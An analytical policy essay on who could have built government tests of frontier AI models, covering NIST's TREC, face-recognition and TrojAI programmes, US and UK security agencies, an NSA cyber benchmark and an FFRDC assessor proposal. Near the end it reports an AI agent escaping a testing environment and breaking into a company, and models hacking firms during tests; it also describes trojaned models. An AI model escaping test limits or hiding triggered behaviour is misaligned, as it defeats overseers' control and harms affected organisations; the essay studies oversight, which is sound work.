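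Governments could have relied less on this willingness by paying more. Raising the pay of 30 senior testers from £145,000 to £450,000 would cost about £9.2 million a year, or 14% of the UK institute's £66 million budget. The UK government could have afforded that, but ministers would have struggled to defend the salaries. The same rise for ten testers would cost about $4.1 million, or two-fifths of the US centre's usual $10 million budget. Each willing recruit was therefore worth more to the US centre, relative to its budget, than to the UK institute.

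The community may also have helped governments recognise good candidates. Wallich said that standard civil service practices, such as hiding applicants' names and using uniform interview panels, can make it harder to identify people with niche technical skills. A department with one AI researcher was poorly placed to tell excellent evaluators from those who were merely confident. Recommendations from the early recruits probably helped.

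On the available evidence, the safety community probably contributed more through its willingness to take government jobs than through rare skill, which mattered mainly in 2023 and early 2024. The UK institute could test this by publishing two figures for each year: the share of applicants who failed its technical tests, and the share of successful applicants who declined the job over pay. A high failure rate in 2023 that later fell would suggest that a shortage of skill limited hiring early on. If many strong candidates passed but declined over pay, a government prepared to pay more could have hired a good team from elsewhere.

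## Whether NIST could have built the tests from its own measurement programmes

NIST was the obvious place to look for other testers, because the US centre belonged to it and NIST scientists outside the centre had been testing other people's software since the early 1990s. They had kept test data secret, scored rival products by the same rules and persuaded companies to take part without legal power to compel them. Most of that experience would have carried over to frontier models. The important exception was elicitation (getting the best performance out of a system), which NIST had nearly always left to developers.

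### Search engines

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began with a request from Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Around 1990, he asked Donna Harman, a NIST computer scientist, to build a large collection of documents for testing search software. The largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, and companies doubted that methods developed on so few documents would work on real archives. Harman assembled about 750,000. She then suggested opening the collection to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. About 25 organisations took part in the first workshop in 1992, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study that NIST commissioned.

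Each TREC cycle takes a year. Researchers propose tasks in November, and a committee chooses among them in December. Participants usually receive the documents in spring and build their systems. The organisers release the final questions only near the end, so teams typically have just two or three weeks to run their systems and submit results, according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*. Each team uses its own computers and returns a ranked list of documents for every question. NIST and the organisers score the lists by October, and everyone meets in November to discuss what worked.

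Because nobody could read 750,000 documents for every question, NIST typically has people judge only the top 100 from each participant's list and treats the rest as irrelevant. Many of the judges are former intelligence analysts. When the subject was genomics, the organiser won an outside grant to hire specialists.

The usual score, average precision, is higher when a system ranks relevant documents nearer the top. Suppose a question has two relevant documents, and a system ranks them first and fourth. The share of documents so far that are relevant is 1.0 at the first rank (one out of one) and 0.5 at the fourth (two out of four). The system's score for that question is the average of the two, 0.75, and NIST averages the scores over all the questions.

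The contest seems to have improved search software a good deal. A group at Cornell kept a copy of the system it entered in each of the first eight years, then ran all eight copies on every year's test. The latest copies scored about twice as high as the earliest, according to Voorhees's *TREC* (2007). Researchers surveyed by Rowe and colleagues credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. That figure deserves some caution because nearly all the US respondents had used TREC's materials themselves.

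TREC, NIST's yearly contest, was also cheap, at about $29 million over 19 years, or $1.5 million a year. But Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told Rowe and colleagues that from the early 2000s it had not kept up with the amounts of data web search companies used.

Wayne doubted that another agency or a private company would have seen the broader uses of the project as Harman did. Harman had already built a search system and a test collection at NIST before DARPA contacted her, so the programme started with an expert in the technology it would test. NIST could not assume it would have such an expert for frontier models in 2023.

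### Face recognition

NIST tested commercial face recognition software in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. It switched to continuous testing in 2017 so that a company could submit a product at any time, as SecureIDNews' *NIST launches ongoing face recognition test to evaluate accuracy* reported.

In these tests NIST runs the software itself. A developer sends a compiled program, and NIST staff first check that it gives the same output on their machines as on the developer's. They then time it, run it on hidden photographs and publish a report. The program may not learn from the photographs or contact any server. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops testing that developer's products and deletes its reports on them. Each developer can usually submit only once every four months, which makes it harder to tune a product to the hidden test by trial and error. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing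 Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out these rules and lists child-exploitation images among those the software may have to process. NIST could never distribute such images, so its staff had experience with test data far more sensitive than newspaper articles.

In December 2019 NIST published results for nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers, based on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The accuracy of most algorithms varied widely between demographic groups. An agency choosing a product could compare error rates for the people it was likely to photograph, and a developer could see whether its rivals had the same problem.

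### Trojaned models and the risk framework

NIST's closest preparation for frontier testing was TrojAI, a programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, so normal testing doesn't reveal it. For example, a model might read traffic signs correctly until somebody puts a red polygon on one.

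*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that eleven NIST staff worked on the tests with people from three outside laboratories. The test teams built 19,264 models and hid trojans in about half of them. Outside researchers then wrote programs to detect which models had trojans. NIST ran those programs on models withheld from the researchers, inside virtual machines with no network connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

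By 2023, some NIST staff knew how to run untrusted code on AI hardware and score a search for concealed behaviour. They had also struggled with false alarms, because detectors often flagged models that were merely inaccurate. But they always knew which models contained trojans, because the test teams had planted them, whereas there is no such record of the dangerous abilities a frontier model has.

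A government that wanted a test of GPT-4 in 2023 could not have got one from TrojAI. The TrojAI team could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first round to use such models is dated April 2024. Large language models account for 194 of the programme's 19,264 models, or 1%, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues concluded that the usual detection methods required too much computation to be feasible for today's largest models.

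NIST's best-known AI product, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, was even less like a test. It is a voluntary guide that sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It encourages organisations to measure how their systems behave, but supplies no test questions, software or pass marks. Two organisations from the safety community, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with existential risk), joined Microsoft and others in discussions of the framework, according to AIPressRoom's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*.

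### What frontier testing required that these programmes did not

| | TREC | Face recognition tests | Dangerous capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fixed questions about a fixed set of documents | Matching photographs of the same person | Any route to severe harm that the testers can think of |
| Score | Average over all questions | Error rates over very large sets of images | The most the model can do |
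| Test data | Questions hidden until shortly before the deadline, then released | Hidden photographs, kept at NIST | Often private, sometimes dangerous to publish |
| Why developers volunteer | Free data and early sight of other teams' work | An independent comparison that buyers can read | Political pressure, reputation and help with safeguards |
| Speed | One year | Continuous since 2017, with a four-month wait between a developer's entries | Days or weeks around a model's release |

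An average success rate can greatly understate the risk from a dangerous ability. A model that completes a cyberattack in 2% of attempts would rank near the bottom of an ordinary leaderboard, but an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). NIST's statisticians could easily have done this calculation and changed the scoring in an afternoon.

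However, changing the scoring would not have drawn out a model's best performance. Developers of search and face recognition systems wanted to do well, so they tuned their systems before NIST tested them. An AI company has much less reason to help its model excel at a test of weapons knowledge. The government's testers therefore have to do the elicitation themselves, and NIST's tests had given its staff little practice at it. Even in TrojAI, the outside teams did most of the searching.

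NIST might have partly solved this problem by turning elicitation into a contest, as the US centre later did in a similar way with Gray Swan's contest to hijack AI agents. Staff in NIST's older programmes had plenty of experience with such events, and could probably have helped to run one without anyone from an alignment nonprofit. But a company would be reluctant to open an unreleased model to hundreds of strangers, so pre-deployment testing would still have needed a small, trusted team that was good at elicitation.

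The open-ended choice of task was less of an obstacle. TREC's organisers had always taken ideas from outside, usually from universities, as well as many of the data sets. NIST could likewise have asked intrusion specialists for cyber tasks and biologists for questions about pathogens, but it would have needed to know which experts to ask. A call for proposals in 2023 would probably have brought in few detailed tests of whether a model could copy itself unless safety researchers had responded.

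To test frontier models, NIST would have had to give up one of its best protections for keeping test material secret. Its face recognition tests forbid software to contact a server, but frontier testers had to work through the AI companies' own servers. NIST could have accepted the British testers' terms for unclassified material, but classified tests would have needed other agencies.

Companies would probably have volunteered for a NIST test too. Participants told Rowe and colleagues that they valued TREC partly because NIST was a neutral organiser. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements for the US centre to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Government officials can negotiate access like this regardless of the testers' backgrounds.

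It is harder to judge how quickly NIST could have built the tests. The face recognition team ran a test every few years for 17 years before it moved to continuous testing. TrojAI's first round came in June 2020, about 16 months after IARPA presented the programme to potential researchers, though some of that time was spent choosing contractors. A NIST team working in its usual way would have missed many model releases in its first year or two. It might have moved faster under pressure from the White House, as the centre did.

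### What NIST staff built after 2023

NIST's AI work now has two main parts (NIST, 2026): the US centre, and the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the older testing programmes. The laboratory's projects since 2023 are the closest thing to evidence of what NIST would have built without the centre's recruits.

One of NIST's measurement programmes, GenAI, tests both systems that generate content and systems that try to detect it. It began with a pilot in 2024, and six authors published the results of the pilot's text test in June 2025. NIST scheduled the next text round and a contest on image watermarks for October 2026. The gap between the pilot and its results would have been far too long for pre-deployment testing, although a pilot with outside participants does not need quick results.

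NIST launched another programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in May 2024. It combines tests of the model, deliberate attacks on it and trials with ordinary users. In one pilot task, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. This was a harmless substitute for protecting sensitive information, much like the British testers' questions about a harmless virus. ARIA's designers wanted to learn how people and AI systems behave together, which tests of a model's maximum ability can easily miss. They did not set out to test whether a model could carry out a network attack.

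The laboratory's most ambitious effort is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. Outside experts supply a task and an unpublished data set, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests on its own isolated system. According to the road map by NIST (2026), the platform started with three tasks (image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety) and results from a single model. Staff plan to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, including some with controlled but unclassified data, but the timing depends on capacity and outside interest.

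In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a method for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method's four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. As with the risk framework, users have to write the tests themselves.

None of these projects tests for dangerous capabilities. When the laboratory's staff could choose their projects, they mostly extended the kind of testing they already did well, with hidden data, defined tasks and comparable scores. This is moderately good evidence that a NIST team without outside recruits would have tested for ordinary capabilities first and dangerous ones later. It is not strong evidence, because the centre had already taken on testing for dangerous capabilities and the laboratory had no reason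 to duplicate its work.

NIST scientists were also useful inside the centre. The centre's first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had led work on the risk framework, and the laboratory's staff helped with the statistical guide by Keller and colleagues. The two groups' skills complemented each other, so NIST's scientists could have replaced some of the outside recruits, but probably not those best at elicitation.

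### Whether money or expertise was the tighter limit

NIST was certainly short of money. *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reported that a National Academies study had endorsed a plan to more than triple NIST's construction and maintenance budget for over a decade. In March 2023 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said its scientists worked in facilities "decaying and flooding every day" (Research Professional News, *AAAS 2023*, 2023). A year later The Washington Post found black mould, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet connections and minimal staffing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of its investigation.

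Cuts to NIST's workforce were a more direct obstacle to AI testing than its leaking laboratories, since a chatbot can be tested on a company's servers. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that NIST froze hiring, took fewer students and postdocs and cut back some programmes after Congress reduced its 2024 budget. At the hearing where the director testified, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee praised NIST's AI work but worried that its new duties would draw attention from its core programmes. NIST would have had to staff a testing team from those programmes or obtain an exemption from the hiring freeze.

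NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI in its 2025 budget, nearly five times the US centre's usual annual funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) urged Congress to grant the full request, arguing that NIST could not carry out its new duties without enough money. The group was lobbying for the increase, but its argument is hard to dispute for a programme as large as Britain's.

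A first team would have cost much less. Eleven testers, the number of NIST staff on TrojAI, would have cost about $2.8 million a year before computing, at the $250,000 per person assumed for the US centre. The centre's $10 million could have covered that. NIST also had a long record of getting funding from other agencies. DARPA funded the start of TREC, and IARPA funded TrojAI. A lack of money therefore probably did not prevent NIST from assembling a small team in 2023, although it would have limited how fast the team could grow.

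Expertise was the tighter limit at the start. NIST could have supplied the statistics, secure data handling, scoring and much of the software. With help from outside specialists, it could probably have produced decent sets of questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But it lacked people experienced in elicitation and in designing tests for loss of control. Its own scientists could have learned elicitation, but without an experienced colleague they might have needed about a year, while new models kept appearing.

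More money would have helped NIST recruit that colleague, so the two limits are partly linked. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposed a foundation that could bring in outside expertise and more flexible funding, which suggests that extra appropriations alone would not have solved the problem. Still, two or three people with the right experience would have helped a NIST team in 2023 more than several million dollars without them.

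A team of long-serving NIST scientists would have been harder for the government to dismiss than the team it hired. When job cuts threatened NIST in February 2025, most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation, according to Fortune (2025). Most scientists transferred from TREC or the face recognition tests would have finished probation years before. However, they would have started more slowly on frontier models.

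## Whether national laboratories, defence and intelligence agencies could have done the work

NIST's testing programmes had little to do with weapons or network intrusions. In 2023 the national laboratories and security agencies employed people who knew more about nuclear weapons, pathogens and hacking than almost anyone in the safety community, and they had secure computers for handling that knowledge. But few of their staff had ever tried to get the best performance out of a large language model.

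| Candidate | Relevant staff in 2023 | Secure computing | Known access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department laboratories | Weapons scientists, biologists, computer scientists | Classified networks and supercomputers | From April 2024 |
| DARPA and IARPA | Programme managers who hire outside teams | Mostly through contractors | Through a DARPA contest announced in August 2023 |
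| Pentagon's AI office | Specialists in buying and testing military AI | Military networks | None known |
| National Security Agency | Hackers, codebreakers, mathematicians | Very large and classified | None known |
| Defence FFRDCs | Cybersecurity and machine learning engineers | Secure facilities under contract | None known |
| GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre | Intrusion and network defence specialists | Large and classified | None known outside the UK taskforce |
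| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Chemical and biological defence scientists | Secure laboratories | None known outside the UK taskforce |

No intelligence agency is known to have had an arrangement with an AI company in 2023, but a private one could have existed. Lack of access was also the easiest gap to close, because political leaders could ask the companies for it, as Sunak did.

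### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

The Energy Department was already an obvious candidate in October 2023, when President Biden gave it 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

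Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Unlike the British testers, NNSA's experts could presumably ask about secrets directly. They could also judge the answers. It can take classified knowledge to tell whether a chatbot's description of a weapon component is right, nearly right or wrong, and no alignment nonprofit could have supplied that knowledge.

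NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard together after a year of tests, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters might be dangerous, and Anthropic used it to develop a classifier, a program that sorts harmless conversations from worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they tested it on more than 300 prompts, invented to protect the privacy of real users, and that NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Anthropic then began using the classifier on Claude. It promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share the approach with other companies through an industry body.

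NNSA's testing is the best public evidence that a security agency could test frontier models with its own staff. But it covers only one subject and began a year after the UK taskforce. Anthropic, whose safety teams belong to the AI safety community, also supplied the model and did much of the engineering. NNSA's detailed findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its experts drew out the model's full capabilities.

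### Biology at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of NNSA's laboratories, announced a biology study with OpenAI in July 2024. The two planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts perform and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. OpenAI said the laboratory's "new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group" would lead the work, which suggests that Los Alamos had no dedicated team for this in 2023.

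In December 2025 the laboratory reported a pilot that tested beginners instead of experts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how employees with no experience of laboratory biology had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to produce a marker molecule, and have the result confirmed by mass spectrometry. Some could use an AI reasoning model, while a control group had only the internet.

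This kind of experiment comes closer to measuring the real danger because it tests whether a beginner would succeed in the lab, which reading a chatbot's answers can't show. However, the pilot appeared 17 months after the announcement, by which time OpenAI had released several stronger models. Such studies can inform policy but take too long to help a company decide whether to release a model next month.

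Los Alamos National Laboratory was interested in more than misuse. It described its first year with OpenAI as an investigation of how bioscience researchers could use AI safely. Its scientists would probably have started with that question if the government had left the subject entirely to them.

The US centre brought the national laboratories into its own work. In November 2024 NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, chaired by the centre. Ten Energy Department laboratories joined, along with the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's AI office, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. Each was to contribute expertise and equipment and take part in joint tests, and by May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies. Officials evidently thought the specialists would benefit from working with a team that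 knew the models. They may also have chosen the centre because AI testing was its whole job, so its role as chair is only weak evidence that nobody else could have led.

### DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office

DARPA showed a way to get around the shortage of people skilled at elicitation. In August 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed their technology and expertise. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, so it knew many of the right answers. It also offered millions of dollars in prizes, which gave competitors a strong reason to get the best performance out of the models.

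DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced good cyber tasks and strong elicitation without a government team of safety researchers. However, it ran until August 2025, and it aimed to improve defensive software, not to find out how dangerous a particular model was. DARPA also employs few researchers of its own. If it had taken on the job of testing unreleased models, it would have hired contractors, and in 2023 a sensible programme manager would probably have approached ARC Evals. IARPA works similarly, and in its TrojAI programme NIST and outside laboratories did the testing.

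The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, by contrast, was mainly concerned with whether a model would be reliable enough for soldiers and analysts to use. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force under the office to study military uses of generative AI, and early in 2024 the office hired a private company, Scale AI, to develop ways of testing language models.

The Pentagon's AI office was probably the least ready of the American candidates to replace the centre. Even for defence testing, the Pentagon lacked standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, especially for open-ended uses, according to a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The memo dates from Pete Hegseth's time as defence secretary, so the gap lasted at least into 2025.

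### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was the strongest American candidate for cyber tests. In autumn 2023 it announced an AI Security Center within its existing centre for working with industry, according to The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*. The new centre's main task was to protect AI systems from attack, rather than to measure what those systems could do to others. The NSA advertises decades of AI expertise on its website, but most of that must predate large language models.

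By April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, Axios reported, although the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. In June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that, according to the general who heads the NSA, the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official said the testing took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, KIRO 7 reported. The NSA declined to comment, so the public has only Warner's second-hand summary. If he was even roughly right, government staff ran a test that no team of outside recruits could have arranged. The NSA can test a model against the networks it defends, whereas the UK institute has to build imitation networks.

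The NSA still needed a company to supply the model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the administration's export restrictions.

### The British agencies

Britain could have put its taskforce inside GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2023 GCHQ had skilled hackers, secure computers and years of work on AI. Its National Cyber Security Centre was used to working with private companies. Ministers could have called on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at the Ministry of Defence for chemistry and biology.

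The cyber centre's publications give some idea of where it would have started. In November 2023 it issued guidelines with CISA on building AI systems securely, and in January 2024 it published a forecast of how AI would affect cyberattacks over the next two years. Both were useful, but rested on expert judgment and did not report tests of particular models.

By February 2025 the defence laboratory and the cyber centre were helping the UK institute. Kyle (2025) also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research as a partner, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle didn't credit any of these partners with a particular test, so their share of the institute's work is unclear and could have been anything from writing the most important questions to only checking the answers.

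The institute also took a leader from GCHQ, Adam Beaumont, so the safety community and the intelligence agencies were not really rivals. Without the safety community, a team led by GCHQ would probably have produced respectable cyber tests, but it would have found it harder to recruit researchers from AI companies, since many of them wanted to publish and few had security clearance.

### The NSA's new role in June 2026

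For two years the American agencies mostly worked alongside the US centre. President Trump then gave some of them the lead on cyber tests, which was a partial natural experiment in how a security agency would handle the job.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. NIST has only a consulting role in the design. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

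The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out compulsory licences, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The agency could presumably run its benchmark on any model it can buy or download.

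Officials met the 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official announced that the tests were final but did not explain what they measured or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

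Finishing a framework in sixty days is impressively fast, given that the UK taskforce needed 11 weeks just to grow from one researcher to about seven. But a framework is mainly an agreement about who will supply what and when. To judge whether the tests work, an outsider would also need to know whether companies had handed over their models, the tasks had run properly and the testers had got each model to perform at its full ability.

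Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50. Skilled testers could get a model to complete 60, but the NSA's less experienced team gets it to complete only 40. The NSA would then wrongly decide that the model was not covered, despite having followed every step of the framework, and the company could release it without the extra review.

Little information made public since August settles these questions. At the end of that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," but did not say whether any company had supplied an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House had already told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the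 right had asked for the framework to be published. In a lawsuit over the same records, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the order made only the benchmark secret, not the framework. That seems right, based on the order's wording.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. This was the government's best-known action against a frontier model in those months, but it is not evidence about the benchmark, which was not due until a month after the bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), officials had apparently acted on a tip from another company.

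### How 2026 differed from 2023

The 2026 experiment is an imperfect test of whether the agencies could have done the work, because the NSA began with several years of other people's work. Inspect was free to download, and METR had published advice on elicitation. The US centre had completed more than 40 assessments and had testing agreements with all the leading American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2024. With less earlier work to use, an agency that needed 60 days in 2026 could easily have needed a year in 2023.

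The models had also changed. GPT-4 often needed careful prompting to make progress in a test, so an unskilled tester could miss much of what it could do. A model that breaks into defended systems within hours will look dangerous to almost anyone who tests it. The NSA therefore needed less skill at elicitation in 2026 than it would have three years earlier, at least to recognise the most dangerous models.

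Other differences made the job harder in 2026. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The NSA had avoided deep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the benchmark. In 2023, before these cuts, CISA might have been a better partner, though it would have had no more experience with frontier models.

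The 2026 case probably makes the agencies look faster than they would have been in 2023. It is decent evidence that they can organise a testing programme quickly once the president orders it, but almost no evidence about the quality of their tests. The US and UK governments could learn more by having the NSA and the UK institute test the same ten models separately. They could then publish only how often the two teams agreed, which would reveal nothing secret about the benchmark.

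### The proposal for FFRDC assessors

The order lets the NSA help write the benchmark and then decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Iris Liu criticised this concentration of authority. She argued that without an outside check, the agency could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and nobody with the right expertise would be able to catch the mistake. Developers also have less reason to volunteer for a test they cannot examine.

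Liu proposed that the Pentagon hand the testing to federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), nonprofit laboratories that work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. She named MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four already do classified work on cybersecurity or machine learning.

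Under Liu's plan, the agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer would give its model directly to one of the laboratories, which would test it on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each standard, the laboratory would tell its sponsor that the model exceeded the threshold, that it fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would make the final decision. She modelled this arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write the reports and government officials decide. The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea because it lets testers admit that they may not have brought out a model's full ability.

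| Item | Estimate in the proposal |
|---|---|
| First-year cost | $30–75 million |
| Later annual cost | $20–50 million |
| Evaluations a year, at first | 15–30 |
| Staff-years for running evaluations | 20–30 |
| Staff-years for secure computing | 12–18 |
| Staff-years for reports | 6–10 |

On paper, the staff would be easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists says Congress limits Pentagon FFRDC work to 6,053 staff-years a year, so even 58 staff-years would be less than 1% of the limit. Money is a bigger obstacle. After the first year, each evaluation would cost between about $0.7 million ($20 million for 30 evaluations) and $3.3 million ($50 million for 15). If the US centre spent about $10 million a year from early 2024, its first 40 evaluations cost about $0.5 million each. The classified tests might well be more thorough, but Liu argues against using the centre partly because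 it has too little money, and Congress could fix that by giving it the same budget.

Liu's claim that FFRDCs would have no stake in the result is a little too strong. AI companies don't fund them, which is an advantage, but the Pentagon does, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A laboratory that depends on the Pentagon for its next contract may hesitate to report that the Pentagon's own benchmark is bad. Liu concedes that the laboratories are not perfectly insulated, and she is probably right that they would still be better than an agency checking its own work.

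The four laboratories could have started in 2023, because they already had the contracts, secure buildings and cleared engineers. But they lacked practice with frontier models, and Liu doesn't explain how they would acquire it. RAND's experience is encouraging. It operates FFRDCs of its own, and in January 2024 it published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The model made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. However, Open Philanthropy had funded RAND's work on AI, so RAND is not a clear example of an alternative to the safety community.

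The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, partly because an FFRDC can recruit more flexibly than a government office. The new laboratory would have had to hire in the same market as the US centre, and would probably have hired many of the same people.

### Expertise, secrecy and scope

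The security agencies' strongest qualification for the job was their knowledge of particular threats. They could have written better nuclear tests than anyone else, and cyber tests at least as good as those the institutes produced. Secrecy also helps in some ways, because nobody can accidentally train a model on a classified benchmark, and such a benchmark can include real weaknesses that no responsible person would publish.

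Secrecy also has drawbacks. A developer can fix a flaw only if somebody explains it, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". Outside researchers cannot find mistakes in tasks they never see, and faulty tasks are common even in well-known public tests. Clearance takes months and in the US normally requires citizenship, which would have excluded many machine learning researchers from a classified team when such researchers were already scarce.

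An agency team might have shared some of its work. GCHQ gave away CyberChef, a popular tool for decoding data, and the NSA gave away Ghidra, which helps analysts reverse-engineer software. Either agency might have released something like Inspect, but neither would likely have published regular findings about named companies' models, as the UK institute does.

The NSA also has a use for the abilities it measures. According to Defense One, it has been examining whether Mythos can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants the most capable hacking model may be very good at finding out what that model can do, but less eager for the company to weaken it. Developers might reasonably worry about this before handing over an unreleased system.

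The hardest problem is the narrow scope of the agencies' work. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The think tank IAPS called that focus understandable but warned that later models may raise other concerns. NNSA covered nuclear weapons and Los Alamos covered biology, so a government could have staffed most of a testing programme with its own specialists. But none of the agencies is publicly known to have built tests for models that act outside human control, the subject on which the safety community had done most of the early work.

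By August 2026, AI companies had reported real cases of losing control of a model. Shortly before the framework was finished, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A cyber benchmark can show that a model is able to do such things, but finding out whether it will stay within the limits of a test requires different experiments, which the June order did not assign to anyone.

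## Whether university machine learning groups could have supplied the testers

University researchers had tested dozens of language models by the end of 2022, but few of these researchers knew much about weapons or network intrusions. The security agencies understood those threats but had little practice with language models.

Several kinds of academics could have been useful. Benchmark groups write standard tests and run many models through them. Researchers in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had spent years examining whether high scores on such tests reflect the abilities they appear to show. Robustness and security researchers look for inputs that make a system fail, which is close to testing a chatbot's safeguards. Psychologists and other social scientists run trials with human participants, the best way to find out whether a chatbot makes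 a beginner better at a dangerous task.

### What Stanford's HELM team tested

The best-documented example is the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmark that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) built it from scenarios, which are uses for a model (such as answering anatomy questions), and metrics, which are qualities to measure (such as accuracy or resistance to typing errors).

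In a typical run, the software gives the model five solved examples and then a new question, such as which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. It compares the model's reply with the correct answer, homeostasis, and repeats this for up to 1,000 questions. The team ran the process with three sets of examples, because the choice of examples can change the score.

| | HELM at its release |
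|---|---|
| Models | 30, from 12 organisations |
| Scenarios | 42 (16 core, 26 targeted at particular skills and risks) |
| Runs (one model on one scenario) | 4,939 |
| Fees for commercial models | $38,001 |
| Computing for open models | About 19,500 GPU hours |
| Authors | 50 |
| Time | About a year |

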